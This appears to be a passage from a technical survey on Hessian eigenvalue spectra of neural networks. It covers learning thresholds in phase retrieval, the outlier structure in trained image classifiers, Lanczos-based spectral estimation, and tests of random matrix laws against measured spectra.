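The theory is less accurate for runs that started with some overlap with the signal, which succeeded with fewer samples than predicted. The failed runs had drifted to a higher overlap before getting stuck, which explains part of the gap. The count is also an average over landscapes, so rare ones can dominate it, and some steps of the derivation are not rigorous.

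### Easy and hard directions in two-layer networks

The same mechanism appears in networks that have to learn several hidden directions. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study labels that depend on a Gaussian input only through its components $u = (u_1,\dots,u_k)$ along $k$ unknown directions. The model is a two-layer network

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \beta_j\,\phi(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

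in which gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights $w_j$.

They call a set of directions hard if the input's components along it still average to zero given the label and the components along the other hidden directions. In phase retrieval the only hidden direction is hard, since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely for a given label. If the label is a generic symmetric function of $u_1$ and $u_2$, the direction of $u_1+u_2$ is easy, but the direction of $u_1-u_2$ is hard because swapping $u_1$ and $u_2$ flips the sign of $u_1-u_2$ without changing the label.

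Under suitable conditions, gradient descent learns the easy directions within a fixed number of steps, however large the dimension. Montanari and Wang prove that the weights remain nearly perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps. During these steps the weights still adapt to the training samples, so the network overfits to some extent before it learns any hard direction.

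For a single neuron with $\beta = 1$, the Hessian is again a weighted sample covariance matrix, with

$$D = \ell''\,\phi'(w^\top x+b)^2 + \ell'\,\phi''(w^\top x+b).$$

In a wide network, the Gauss-Newton matrix hardly affects the lowest eigenvalues. After multiplying the Hessian by $N$, its smallest eigenvalue is within $C/N$ of the smallest eigenvalue of its residual part, for some constant $C$. The residual part has one block per neuron, with sample weights proportional to $\ell'\phi''$.

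### A Hessian on the training data

The theory of Ben Arous and colleagues for Gaussian mixtures required the Hessian to be computed on fresh data. Here the weights are trained on the same samples used to compute the Hessian, which should in principle invalidate the leave-one-out argument. Montanari and Wang get around this by examining how much the training run reveals about the data matrix $X$.

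Each gradient step uses $X$ only through its products with a few vectors, so a fixed number of steps depends on $X$ along only a fixed number of directions. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the rest of $X$ is as random as before. The Hessian then equals one built from fresh inputs with the same sample weights, plus a matrix whose rank does not grow with the dimension. A matrix of such low rank cannot change the bulk, so the bulk equation holds with the distribution of $D$ at that step. One can compute this distribution step by step with dynamical mean-field theory, a set of equations for the joint distribution of the network's scores and the true scores.

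Outliers can have several causes here, including the path that training has taken. Those aligned with the hard directions, however, satisfy a separate and much smaller equation. If $r$ is the number of hard directions and $u_H$ the vector of components along them, it reads

$$\det\!\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\frac{D}{1+cDm(z)}\,u_Hu_H^\top\Big] - zI_r\Big) = 0.$$

For phase retrieval, $r=1$ and this is the earlier outlier equation. The threshold at step $t$ is the smallest number of samples per dimension for which the determinant vanishes at some negative $z$ below the bulk. Above the threshold, the corresponding eigenvector has a definite overlap with the hard directions, while below it none of the lowest eigenvectors does. In a network with several neurons, each block has its own threshold, and the network's threshold is the lowest of these.

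### A GeLU neuron

Montanari and Wang tested the theory by training a single neuron to do phase retrieval. They used the GeLU activation, a smooth variant of the ReLU, and the Huber loss, which keeps $D$ bounded because it is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The calculated threshold is about 4.35 at random initialization, 5.85 after ten steps, and 6.0 when extrapolated to late times.

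They ran 60 trials at each setting in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions and counted a run as successful if the final overlap was at least one half. The success rate rose from nearly zero to nearly one around 6 samples per dimension. For a second, bounded activation that is quadratic near zero, the predicted threshold rises from 2.0 to 3.6 during training, and the observed threshold was again close to the value predicted for late in training.

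These simulations fit the theory better than those for the relative error, even without holding the overlap at zero. A probable reason is that the threshold changes less during training, from 4.35 to 6.0 compared with 1.13 to 6.55 for the relative error, which leaves a narrower range in which early curvature can help.

The best spectral method needs only 0.5 samples per dimension to find a vector correlated with $w_*$, and with fewer samples no method can. The GeLU neuron needs twelve times as many. A spectral method computes an eigenvector of

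$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Psi(y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$$

for a function $\Psi$ that one may choose freely. Gradient descent in effect does the same with $D$ in place of $\Psi(y)$. But the loss, the activation and the training so far determine $D$, and nothing makes it the best choice. Starting gradient descent from the optimal spectral estimate reduced the number of samples it needed by a factor of about five.

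### Delayed generalization

The two stages of training also explain a case of grokking, a sudden drop in test error long after a network has fitted its training data. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 samples per dimension, the GeLU neuron's training loss fell at first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. At around step 80, the overlap with $w_*$ rose sharply and the test loss fell to the level of the training loss. Both losses ended at about 0.6 because one GeLU neuron cannot reproduce the square function.

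During the first stage, the neuron fits peculiarities of the sample. In the second, the overlap grows along the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue. The further this eigenvalue lies below zero, the faster the growth, so the delay should lengthen as the number of samples approaches the threshold. In runs with a smaller learning rate than in the threshold experiment, this is what happened:

| Samples per dimension | When the overlap rose |
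|---|---|
| 5 | never |
| 10 | around step 300 |
| 15 | around step 100 |
| 50 | early, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

Delayed generalization therefore appears only with an intermediate amount of data. Below the threshold the neuron never generalizes, and with plenty of data it hardly overfits.

### What the theorems cover

Montanari and Wang prove their results on the bulk, the outliers and the threshold for any fixed number of steps, as the dimension goes to infinity. The result on the late-time threshold also assumes that the distribution of scores converges. However, escaping along the negative direction takes on the order of $\log p$ steps, which exceeds any fixed number once $p is large enough. The claim that the threshold in the spectrum determines whether gradient descent learns is therefore a hypothesis, supported by a heuristic argument and by the simulations.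 Montanari and Wang also point out that the earlier calculations, which assume that gradient descent ends in threshold states, are in general not exact even in infinite dimensions.

### Wider networks at a random start

Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, asked how the transition at initialization changes when the trained network has more hidden units than the network that produced the labels. Both networks average the squares of their units' scores, and the penalty is $(f-y)^2/\big(2(a+y)\big)$. Phase retrieval is the case where each network has one unit.

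The transition equations show what happens for labels from a single unit when the trained network becomes very wide. At a random start its output is an average of many squared scores and hence close to 1 for every input. Up to a constant factor, the sample weights of the residual part are then

$$D = \frac{1-h_*^2}{a+h_*^2} > -1.$$

Since $1+cmD$ has to stay positive for every possible $D$, $m$ cannot exceed $1/c$. At $m=1/c$, the fraction $mD/(1+cmD)$ simplifies to $(1-h_*^2)/\big(c(1+a)\big)$. The mean of $(1-h_*^2)^2$ is 2, so the second transition equation gives

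$$\frac{2}{c\,(1+a)} = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac np = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

As $a$ goes to zero, this threshold approaches 0.5 samples per dimension, the lowest ratio at which any method can learn something about $w_*$. A wide network's Hessian at a random point thus contains as much usable information as the best spectral method extracts. For labels from $K$ units, the threshold is $K$ times as large.

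The first transition equation does not hold at this point. The bulk ends because $m$ has reached its limit, and its density fades out like $e^{-A/x}$ at distance $x$ from the edge instead of like a square root. This changes the character of the transition. The squared overlap between the outlier's eigenvector $v$ and the signal is

$$(w_*^\top v)^2 = \frac{1}{1 + c\,m'(z)\,\mathbb E\Big[\dfrac{D^2h_*^2}{(1+cDm)^2}\Big]}.$$

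At a square-root edge, $m'$ is infinite, so the overlap grows continuously from zero. At the smooth edge, $m'$ is finite, and the squared overlap jumps to $a/(a+5)$, which is one sixth for $a=1$.

Annesi and colleagues find that, at finite width, adding units generally lowers the threshold and eventually makes the transition discontinuous. However, close to the width where the discontinuity first appears, adding units can raise the threshold slightly.

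In simulations with one unit in each network, the prediction was accurate where the transition is continuous and too high where it is discontinuous. A finite matrix has almost no eigenvalues in the thin tail near a smooth edge, so its smallest bulk eigenvalue stays about $1/\log p$ from the edge, compared with $p^{-2/3}$ for a square-root edge. The outlier is therefore visible earlier than the theory predicts. Extrapolating the overlap down to zero gave an estimate of how early this can happen. The resulting ratio fell steadily with width, even where the infinite-dimensional threshold rose.

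These results all concern the random starting point. It is still not known how width affects the plateau threshold, which limits gradient descent in very high dimensions.

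## Trained image classifiers: the measured spectrum

No formula predicts the Hessian spectrum of a trained image classifier, so researchers measure it. Because the Hessian is too large to store, they estimate its spectrum from Hessian-vector products.

### From Hessian-vector products to a spectral density

For any fixed vector $u$,

$$Hu = \nabla\big(\nabla L(\theta)^\top u\big).$$

The expression in parentheses is a single number, so the software that computes gradients can differentiate it again. One product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

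Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns such products into an estimate of the spectral density. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, adapted this decades-old algorithm to large networks. It first replaces each eigenvalue with a narrow Gaussian bump $g_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$:

$$\phi(t) = \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p g_\sigma(t-\lambda_i) = \frac1p\operatorname{tr} g_\sigma(t - H).$$

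This blurs the density, much like evaluating the Stieltjes transform slightly above the real axis. To estimate the trace, we draw a vector $u$ of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/p$. By the trace lemma, $u^\top g_\sigma(t-H)\,u$ is close to $\phi(t)$ when $p$ is large.

The quadratic form is still a sum over all $p$ eigenvalues, each weighted by $(v_i^\top u)^2$. The Lanczos recurrence replaces it with a sum over a few well-chosen points. Start from $u_1 = u/|u|$ and compute

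$$\beta_j u_{j+1} = Hu_j - \alpha_j u_j - \beta_{j-1}u_{j-1}, \qquad \alpha_j = u_j^\top H u_j,$$

with $\beta_j$ chosen to give $u_{j+1}$ length one. Because $H$ is symmetric, subtracting the last two vectors makes the new one perpendicular to all the earlier ones as well. After $M$ steps, the numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ form a small matrix $T$, with the $\alpha_j$ on the diagonal and the $\beta_j$ next to it. The eigenvalues of $T$ are the points, and the squared first entries of its eigenvectors are the weights. The weighted sum is exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2M-1$, and no other rule with $M$ points can guarantee more.

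Le Cun and colleagues analyzed a Hessian with 999 eigenvalues at 1 and one at 251. Because it has only two distinct eigenvalues, the method finds both exactly in two steps. The outlier's weight should be 0.001, but the estimate from a single random vector has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean, and averaging over ten vectors only reduces this to 0.45 times the mean. The method therefore locates a strong outlier much more reliably than it estimates how many eigenvalues are there.

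### Errors in the measurement

For the bulk, the error from the random vectors is negligible because it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. The error from stopping after $M$ steps falls exponentially with $M$, but more slowly for narrower bumps. Ghorbani and colleagues checked both errors on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. With a bump width of 0.003, 90 steps and ten random vectors, the area between the estimated and the exact smoothed density was 0.0012. Because the estimate is still smoothed, it can't distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.001 from zero.

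Rounding errors also make the Lanczos vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and $T$ then acquires "ghost" copies of eigenvalues it already contains. Ghorbani and colleagues prevented this by correcting each new vector against all earlier ones, which required storing up to 90 vectors, each with one entry per network parameter. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, skipped the correction and accepted the ghosts, so three vectors and one graphics processor were enough. He also computed the top eigenvectors separately and removed them before running Lanczos, which gave a sharper picture of the bulk.

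Both methods require a loss without randomness. Randomly flipping the input images, for example, would change the Hessian from one Hessian-vector product to the next. The computation is also slow. For a network with 11 million parameters trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, 90 steps from one random vector took about 20 hours, half as long as training the network.

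### Small networks, computed exactly

Before researchers applied these methods to large networks, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed complete Hessians of small ones in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016). They found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger outliers, and conjectured that the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data.

Sagun and colleagues tested this the following year. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters. The number of large eigenvalues often equaled the number of clusters, but the count depended on the cutoff used to define "large". For ReLU networks trained on 50 clusters, three cutoff rules gave 49, 50 and 51 outliers. In one run with ten clusters, the same rules gave 2, 14 and 15. For tanh networks, the counts mostly did not match the number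 of clusters.

One experiment tested the effect of size by training networks with 10 to 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 handwritten digits. The large eigenvalues hardly changed. The additional parameters mostly added eigenvalues near zero, and the share of negative eigenvalues stayed about the same.

Because the loss has so many flat directions, solutions that look different may lie in the same valley. Sagun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 images, then continued with batches of 32, which improved accuracy by about one percentage point. The loss jumped after the switch, which suggested a barrier between the two solutions, but they found none along the straight line connecting them.

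### Full-size networks

Papyan confirmed the pattern in VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million parameters. On data sets with ten classes, he found a bulk around zero and about ten outliers. He also computed the two parts of the Hessian separately and found the outliers in the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ but not in the residual part $R$. Most of the bulk came from $R$.

Papyan found that $R$ was never negligible after training, contrary to the suggestion by Sagun and colleagues, and that $G$ sometimes was. This is possible with the cross-entropy loss because both parts can shrink together as the network becomes more confident. If the network gives the correct label a probability of $1-q$, the error signal in $R$ is of order $q$, and so is the second derivative of the loss that multiplies the terms of $G$. With squared error, the second derivative stays at 1, so only $R$ vanishes with the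 errors.

Ghorbani and colleagues followed the spectrum through training. At initialization, large negative eigenvalues dominated, but in a 32-layer network they disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the training run. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

On ImageNet, considerable negative curvature remained at the end of training. The negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434 in absolute value and the positive ones to 0.449. Sagun and colleagues had found only tiny negative eigenvalues after training, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to the use of data sets small enough for a network to fit perfectly.

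They also found that lowering the learning rate late in training made the large eigenvalues smaller, although many researchers expected small steps to lead into sharper minima. Removing a network's shortcut connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, shrank the eigenvalues too, although earlier plots of the loss had suggested that these connections make it smoother.

### Sorting the gradients by class

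Why should the number of outliers match the number of classes? Suppose that the network has one output $f_b$ for each of $k$ classes and predicts class $b$ with probability $\pi_b$. Let $g_{i,b}$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ if its label were $b$. For cross-entropy,

$$g_{i,b} = \sum_{a=1}^k \pi_a(x_i)\,\nabla f_a(x_i) - \nabla f_b(x_i).$$

The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs form the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$, which is the covariance matrix of a label drawn from the predicted probabilities. Hence

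$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{b=1}^k \pi_b(x_i)\,g_{i,b}\,g_{i,b}^\top.$$

An image of a cat contributes its actual gradient and the gradients it would have if its label were "dog" or "truck", each weighted by the probability the network gives that label.

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, grouped these gradients by true class $a$ and candidate label $b$. In the version that he settled on a year later, the weight of a group and its mean are

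$$w_{ab} = \frac1n\sum_{i\in a}\pi_b(x_i), \qquad \bar g_{ab} = \frac{1}{n\,w_{ab}}\sum_{i\in a}\pi_b(x_i)\,g_{i,b}.$$

For each true class, let $w_a$ be the total weight of the wrong labels and $\bar g_a$ the weighted mean of the $\bar g_{ab}$ with $b\ne a$. A weighted second moment equals the contribution of the mean plus the spread around it. Applying this to each group, and then to the wrong-label means within each class, gives

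$$G = \underbrace{\sum_a w_a\,\bar g_a\bar g_a^\top}_{G_{\text{class}}} + \underbrace{\sum_a\sum_{b\ne a} w_{ab}\,(\bar g_{ab}-\bar g_a)(\bar g_{ab}-\bar g_a)^\top}_{G_{\text{cross}}} + \underbrace{\sum_a w_{aa}\,\bar g_{aa}\bar g_{aa}^\top}_{G_{\text{true}}} + \,G_{\text{within}},$$

where $G_{\text{within}}$ is the spread of individual examples around their group means.

The ranks of these matrices explain how many eigenvalues each one contributes. $G_{\text{class}}$ has rank at most $k$, the number of classes. In $G_{\text{cross}}$, each class has $k-1$ deviations whose weighted sum is zero, so the rank is at most $k(k-2)$, or 80 for ten classes. The rank of $G_{\text{within}}$ grows with the number of examples, and this matrix produces the bulk.

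$G_{\text{true}}$ adds nothing new. For every example, the gradients $g_{i,b}$ weighted by $\pi_b$ add up to zero, and summing over a class gives

$$w_{aa}\,\bar g_{aa} = -\,w_a\,\bar g_a.$$

Adding $G_{\text{true}}$ to $G_{\text{class}}$ therefore only multiplies each term of $G_{\text{class}}$ by $1 + w_a/w_{aa}$. If the network gives wrong labels a total probability of 1%, this factor is about 1.01.

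### An example with explicit eigenvalues

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, calculated the three groups of eigenvalues for logistic regression with unlimited data. The class means are perpendicular, each with squared length $s$, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. He assumed that the model always gives the correct label the probability $1-q$ and divides $q$ equally among the others. With $h = 2 - qk/(k-1)$, the eigenvalues are

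$$\lambda_{\text{class}} = \frac{q}{k-1}\big(s(1-q)+h\big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{cross}} = \frac{q}{k-1}\Big(\frac sk+h\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{bulk}} = \frac{q\,h}{k-1}.$$

For ten classes and $s=100$, they change as follows when the model becomes more confident:

| Probability $q$ of all wrong labels together | 10 class eigenvalues | 80 cross-class eigenvalues | Bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (all labels equally likely) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
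| 0.5 | 2.86 | 0.64 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.13 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.0022 |

At the start of training, all 90 outliers coincide, as in the Gaussian mixture at zero parameters. Ten of them then separate from the other 80. The largest eigenvalues rise at first and later fall, because the factor $q(1-q)$ is largest at $q = 1/2$. Papyan measured such a peak on CIFAR-10 in 2018, where $G$ grew until the training error stopped falling quickly and then shrank.

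The outliers also stand out more when the classes are easier to separate. With $s=10$ and $q=0.1$, the class eigenvalues are 5.8 times as large as the bulk eigenvalues, compared with 49 times for $s=100$. Papyan concludes that the ratio of outliers to bulk predicts how often a classifier is wrong. The bulk eigenvalues in this model are all equal because the data are unlimited. With a limited sample, the bulk spreads out and can extend far enough to include the cross-class eigenvalues, as the exact theory for mixtures describes.

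### Removing one component at a time

To test the explanation on a real network, Papyan subtracted each component from the $G$ of a VGG11 network trained on 136 images per class from CIFAR-10:

| Component removed | Change in the spectrum of $G$ |
|---|---|
| $G_{\text{class}}$ | the ten outliers disappear |
| $G_{\text{cross}}$ | a small second cluster disappears |
| $G_{\text{within}}$ | the main bulk disappears |
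| $G_{\text{true}}$ | no visible change |

The second cluster is so faint that it appears only in a spectrum measured on a logarithmic scale. In this network it lay below the main bulk, whereas in the logistic model it lay between the bulk and the outliers. The gap between the cluster and the bulk grew with more training and shrank with more data.

The positions of the outliers provide a numerical check on these experiments, which rely on judging plots by eye. The nonzero eigenvalues of $G_{\text{class}}$ are those of a $k\times k$ matrix of inner products between class means, so computing them requires only averaging gradients and solving a small eigenvalue problem. In Papyan's earlier measurements across three data sets and 20 sample sizes, these eigenvalues were close to the measured outliers but always slightly lower. He points out that random matrix theory predicts such a gap. Sampling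 noise also pushes an outlier above its true value in linear regression.

In two networks trained on ImageNet, the group means of the gradients first clustered by candidate label and switched to clustering by true class after about 10 epochs (passes through the data) in one network and 18 in the other. The formula for $g_{i,b}$ suggests a reason. When the network gives all labels about equal probability, only the term $-\nabla f_b$ depends on the candidate label. Once the network is confident, the gradient is close to $\nabla f_a - \nabla f_b$, and all wrong labels share the term $\nabla f_a$.

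The class structure also matters for optimizers that approximate $G$. KFAC, a widely used approximation, treats each layer's block of $G$ as the product of two matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the error signals that reach it. Because KFAC averages each matrix over all classes before multiplying, it combines the inputs of one class with the errors of another and puts the outliers in the wrong places. Papyan multiplied the matrices separately for each class and then averaged the products, which placed the outliers much more accurately, especially in deep layers.

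### A random model of the same outliers

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, explain the outliers with a random model instead of a decomposition of measured gradients. They model the gradient of each output as a random vector shared by all examples, plus independent noise for each example. The shared vectors form a low-rank signal, so outliers separate from the noise in a BBP transition.

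Their grouping by output resembles what Papyan saw early in training, before the gradients regrouped by true class. Fort and Ganguli also use the model to explain why gradients lie mostly in the outlier directions, why training passes through a region of high curvature before it reaches flatter minima, and why networks can learn even when their weights can move only within a random low-dimensional plane, provided that the plane crosses a region of above-average curvature.

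### Batch normalization

Some classifiers have no strong outliers. Batch normalization subtracts the mean from each unit's input and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated over the current mini-batch. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing it produced large outliers, while adding it moved the outliers back toward the bulk. The result was the same for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

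Papyan traces the effect to the means of the features. In each layer, the mean gradient of a class is approximately the product of the class's mean features and its mean error signal. ReLU features are never negative, so the class means share a large positive component. Batch normalization removes most of this component. The differences between the classes remain, so the outliers shrink but do not vanish.

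Ghorbani and colleagues argue that batch normalization speeds up training because it suppresses the outliers, which otherwise slow progress in all the flatter directions. These directions matter for the loss, since in a converged network without batch normalization, eigenvalues very close to zero contributed almost half of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. The gradient was nearly perpendicular to the direction from the current weights to the final ones.

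As a test, they calculated the batch normalization means and standard deviations over the whole training set instead of each mini-batch. The outliers came back and training became much slower, although the largest eigenvalue was about the same as with ordinary batch normalization. They conclude that sharpness alone does not determine how hard a network is to train. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the outliers, because the modified network also needed a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

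### Does training happen in the outlier directions?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors of the Hessian:

$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{|g_{\text{top}}|^2}{|g|^2}.$$

In three networks trained on images with ten classes, this share started small and soon rose to nearly 1. The subspace changed little after about 100 steps, whereas the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. The subspace was noticeably less stable when it had more than nine dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes.

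Papyan's decomposition gives a reason for the alignment. The identity $w_{aa}\bar g_{aa} = -w_a\bar g_a$ implies that when the network is confident of the correct labels,

$$\nabla L \approx -\sum_a w_a\,\bar g_a.$$

The gradient is therefore approximately a combination of the same $k$ vectors that produce the outliers. Mini-batch gradients also vary mostly in these directions. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) found that on data with ten clusters, the top ten eigenvectors of the Hessian span almost the same subspace as those of the gradients' second-moment matrix, although the two matrices' eigenvalues differ substantially.

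From the alignment, Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may take place mostly in this subspace. To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by $\eta|g|^2$, so a step that keeps only $g_{\text{top}}$ should do almost as well. The second-order term is what makes this doubtful. If the gradient lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L = -\eta\,|g|^2\Big(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

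At the edge of stability, where $\eta\lambda = 2$, a gradient step along the corresponding eigenvector does not reduce the loss. For example, a quadratic loss with eigenvalues 100 and 1 reaches this edge in its steep direction when the learning rate is 0.02. If the weights start 0.2 from the minimum in the steep direction and 5 from it in the shallow one, the gradient's components are 20 and 5, and 94% of its squared length lies in the steep direction. But each step only moves the weights to the opposite side of the minimum in that direction, at the same distance from it. The first step lowers the loss from 14.5 to 14.0, and the entire decrease comes from the shallow direction.

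Noise in the gradients can produce the same alignment. Ghorbani and colleagues show this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that has settled around the minimum of a quadratic loss. If the noise is the same in all directions, the mean squared step along an eigenvector grows roughly with the square of its eigenvalue. These steps move the weights back and forth, mostly in the steepest directions, without making progress.

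In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024), Song, Ahn and Yun directly tested whether training happens in the top subspace, the span of the Hessian's top eigenvectors. When they kept only the part of each update that lay in this subspace, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, the network trained about as well as with the full updates, even though the removed part made up most of each update's length. They found the same at the edge of stability, when using momentum, and with optimizers that adapt the step size for each parameter.

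The alignment Gur-Ari and colleagues measured is therefore real, but it does not mean that learning happens in the outlier directions. It may also be weaker in networks with batch normalization. Ghorbani and colleagues found that adding batch normalization made the gradient much less concentrated in those directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues still found a strong alignment in a convolutional network with batch normalization, but they measured it indirectly, using the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $Hg$.

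Training can still work in a small subspace chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. Its singular values measure how much training amplifies or shrinks a small change to the initial weights. Restricting training to several hundred to about a thousand of the most amplified or most suppressed directions barely raised the final test loss. SGD made no progress in the remaining directions, along which training leaves a change to the initial weights almost unaltered.

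## Small trained networks tested against random matrix laws

The Hessians measured in image classifiers have a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers. Neither the semicircle law nor the Marchenko-Pastur law, which the two models of critical points use, produces this pattern. But a low-rank signal can account for the outliers, so the laws might still describe the bulk.

### The bulk of two image classifiers

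*Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) examined the Hessians of two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. Even with the outliers excluded, neither network's Hessian had a semicircular bulk. Both bulks were lopsided, with a sharp peak at zero.

The random matrix laws fit the two parts of the Hessian no better than they fit the whole. VGG-16 has 15.3 million parameters and the training set supplies 5 million outputs, so the dimension ratio $c$ is about 3. For this ratio, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts that two thirds of the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ are exactly zero and the rest lie between 0.54 and 7.5 times the mean, which leaves a gap just above zero. The measured spectrum of $G$ had no gap. Most of the nonzero eigenvalues lay very close to zero, and the density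 fell quickly from there. Rescaling the law does not help, because closing the gap also shrinks the rest of the bulk to zero.

The residual part $R$ also had a sharp peak at zero, whereas a semicircle is broad and ends abruptly. It had some outliers too, smaller than those of $G$, although Papyan had found none in $R$. Finite size does not plausibly explain the mismatch, because Granziol cites a convergence rate of $p^{-1/4}$ for both laws, which is about 0.02 for ten million parameters.

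More general random matrix models can explain part of the failure. Cross-entropy weights the samples in $G$ unequally, so the bulk equation from logistic regression applies instead of the Marchenko-Pastur law, and correlated features change the bulk further. Granziol's measurements therefore rule out the two standard laws, but not every random matrix model.

### Which landscape results fall

Granziol examines two claims of the spin-glass model: that critical points above a certain loss have many negative eigenvalues, and that those below it form layers sorted by number of negative eigenvalues. The proofs of both claims use the fact that eigenvalues of a GOE matrix are exponentially unlikely to deviate from the semicircle. For matrices with non-Gaussian entries or unequal variances, Granziol finds only much weaker bounds.

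Outliers cause a more direct problem. Suppose we add a matrix $\beta\,uu^\top$ of rank one to a GOE matrix whose semicircle has radius $2s$. As in linear regression, the condition for an outlier fixes the Stieltjes transform, here at $m(\lambda) = -1/\beta$. Inserting this into the semicircle's equation $z = -s^2m - 1/m$ gives

$$\lambda = \beta + \frac{s^2}{\beta} \quad\text{for } |\beta| > s.$$

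For $s=1$ and $\beta=-1.5$, the semicircle ends at $-2$ and one eigenvalue lies at $-2.17$. An eigenvalue that far out is exponentially rare in the spin glass but always present here, so the theorems on rare eigenvalues do not apply. Granziol concludes that both claims are invalid for this reason.

This is too strong if there are only a few outliers, because adding a matrix of rank $r$ changes the number of negative eigenvalues by at most $r$. A critical point with 10,000 negative eigenvalues still has at least 9,990 after adding ten outliers, so the first claim still holds. The layers blur by a few steps, as they already did in the spin-glass model with general activation functions.

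The error in the bulk matters more because Pennington and Bahri's critical loss is positive only if the eigenvalues of $G$ stay away from zero. They pile up next to zero, so the formula is no longer justified. The 3/2 power relating index and loss is better supported, since it requires only a square-root edge and Pennington and Bahri confirmed it on trained networks.

Dropping $R$ does not solve the problem either. Granziol trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly and its loss was about 0.001. The Hessian still had an eigenvalue of $-0.004$ or lower, which $G$ alone could not have produced.

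### Products and sparse matrices

Granziol then looked for random matrices whose spectra have a peak at zero. Since a deep network multiplies weight matrices together, one candidate is a product of $L$ independent Gaussian matrices. For square matrices, its eigenvalues have a density proportional to

$$|\lambda|^{-2+2/L}$$

up to a sharp edge. With two or more factors this density peaks at zero, and its shape agreed very well with the measured spectrum of $R$ in VGG-16. But such a product is not symmetric, and the formula describes eigenvalues spread over the complex plane, while those of $R$ are real. The agreement is thus one of shape and does not make the product a model of $R$.

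Granziol modelled $G$ as a product of five matrices multiplied by its own transpose, which has real, non-negative eigenvalues. The simulated spectra resembled the measured ones. The model also links flat directions to the architecture, because a layer half as wide as the others makes at least half of the eigenvalues zero.

The other candidate is a sparse matrix, in which only about $k$ random entries per row are nonzero. Its spectrum has a peak at zero and tails beyond the semicircle. If $k$ is far below $\log p$ (about 17 for VGG-16), the spectrum has outliers even without any added signal. In sampled rows of VGG-16's Hessian, 84% of the entries were smaller than $10^{-6}$. The remaining 16% amount to more than two million entries per row, so the Hessian is far less sparse than this explanation of the outliers requires. Granziol also concludes that sparsity alone does not determine the spectrum.

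Both ensembles have many eigenvalues near zero, which fits the observation that low-loss paths connect different minima. Granziol did not derive a critical loss or an index from either ensemble, so they do not replace the earlier results from the standard laws.

### The spacing between neighboring eigenvalues

The energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei also lack a semicircular density, but the gaps between neighboring levels are distributed like the gaps between eigenvalues of a GOE matrix. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, looked for the same agreement in neural network Hessians.

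The distribution of the gaps is easiest to derive for a symmetric $2\times2$ matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $d$ and off-diagonal entry $b$. Its eigenvalues differ by

$$\sqrt{(a-d)^2 + (2b)^2}.$$

In the GOE, $a-d$ and $2b$ are independent Gaussians with the same variance, so the gap is the length of a random vector in the plane. Scaling the mean gap to 1 gives the Wigner surmise,

$$\rho(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

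The density is zero at $s=0$ because the eigenvalues coincide only if two independent numbers are both zero. Eigenvalues of random matrices are therefore said to repel each other. Independent random points on a line do not, and their gaps have density $e^{-s}$. Gaps below a tenth of the mean make up 9.5% of gaps for independent points but only 0.8% under the surmise. The surmise is exact only for $2\times2$ matrices, but *Average weighted ratio of consecutive level spacings for infinite-dimensional orthogonal random matrices* (2025) describes it as a good approximation for large ones.

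GOE gaps are not guaranteed. According to *On Chaos in QFT* (2025), Bohigas, Giannoni and Schmit conjectured in the 1980s that the gaps of chaotic quantum systems are distributed like those of a random matrix with the same symmetries. Systems with exactly solvable dynamics should instead have gaps distributed like those between independent points.

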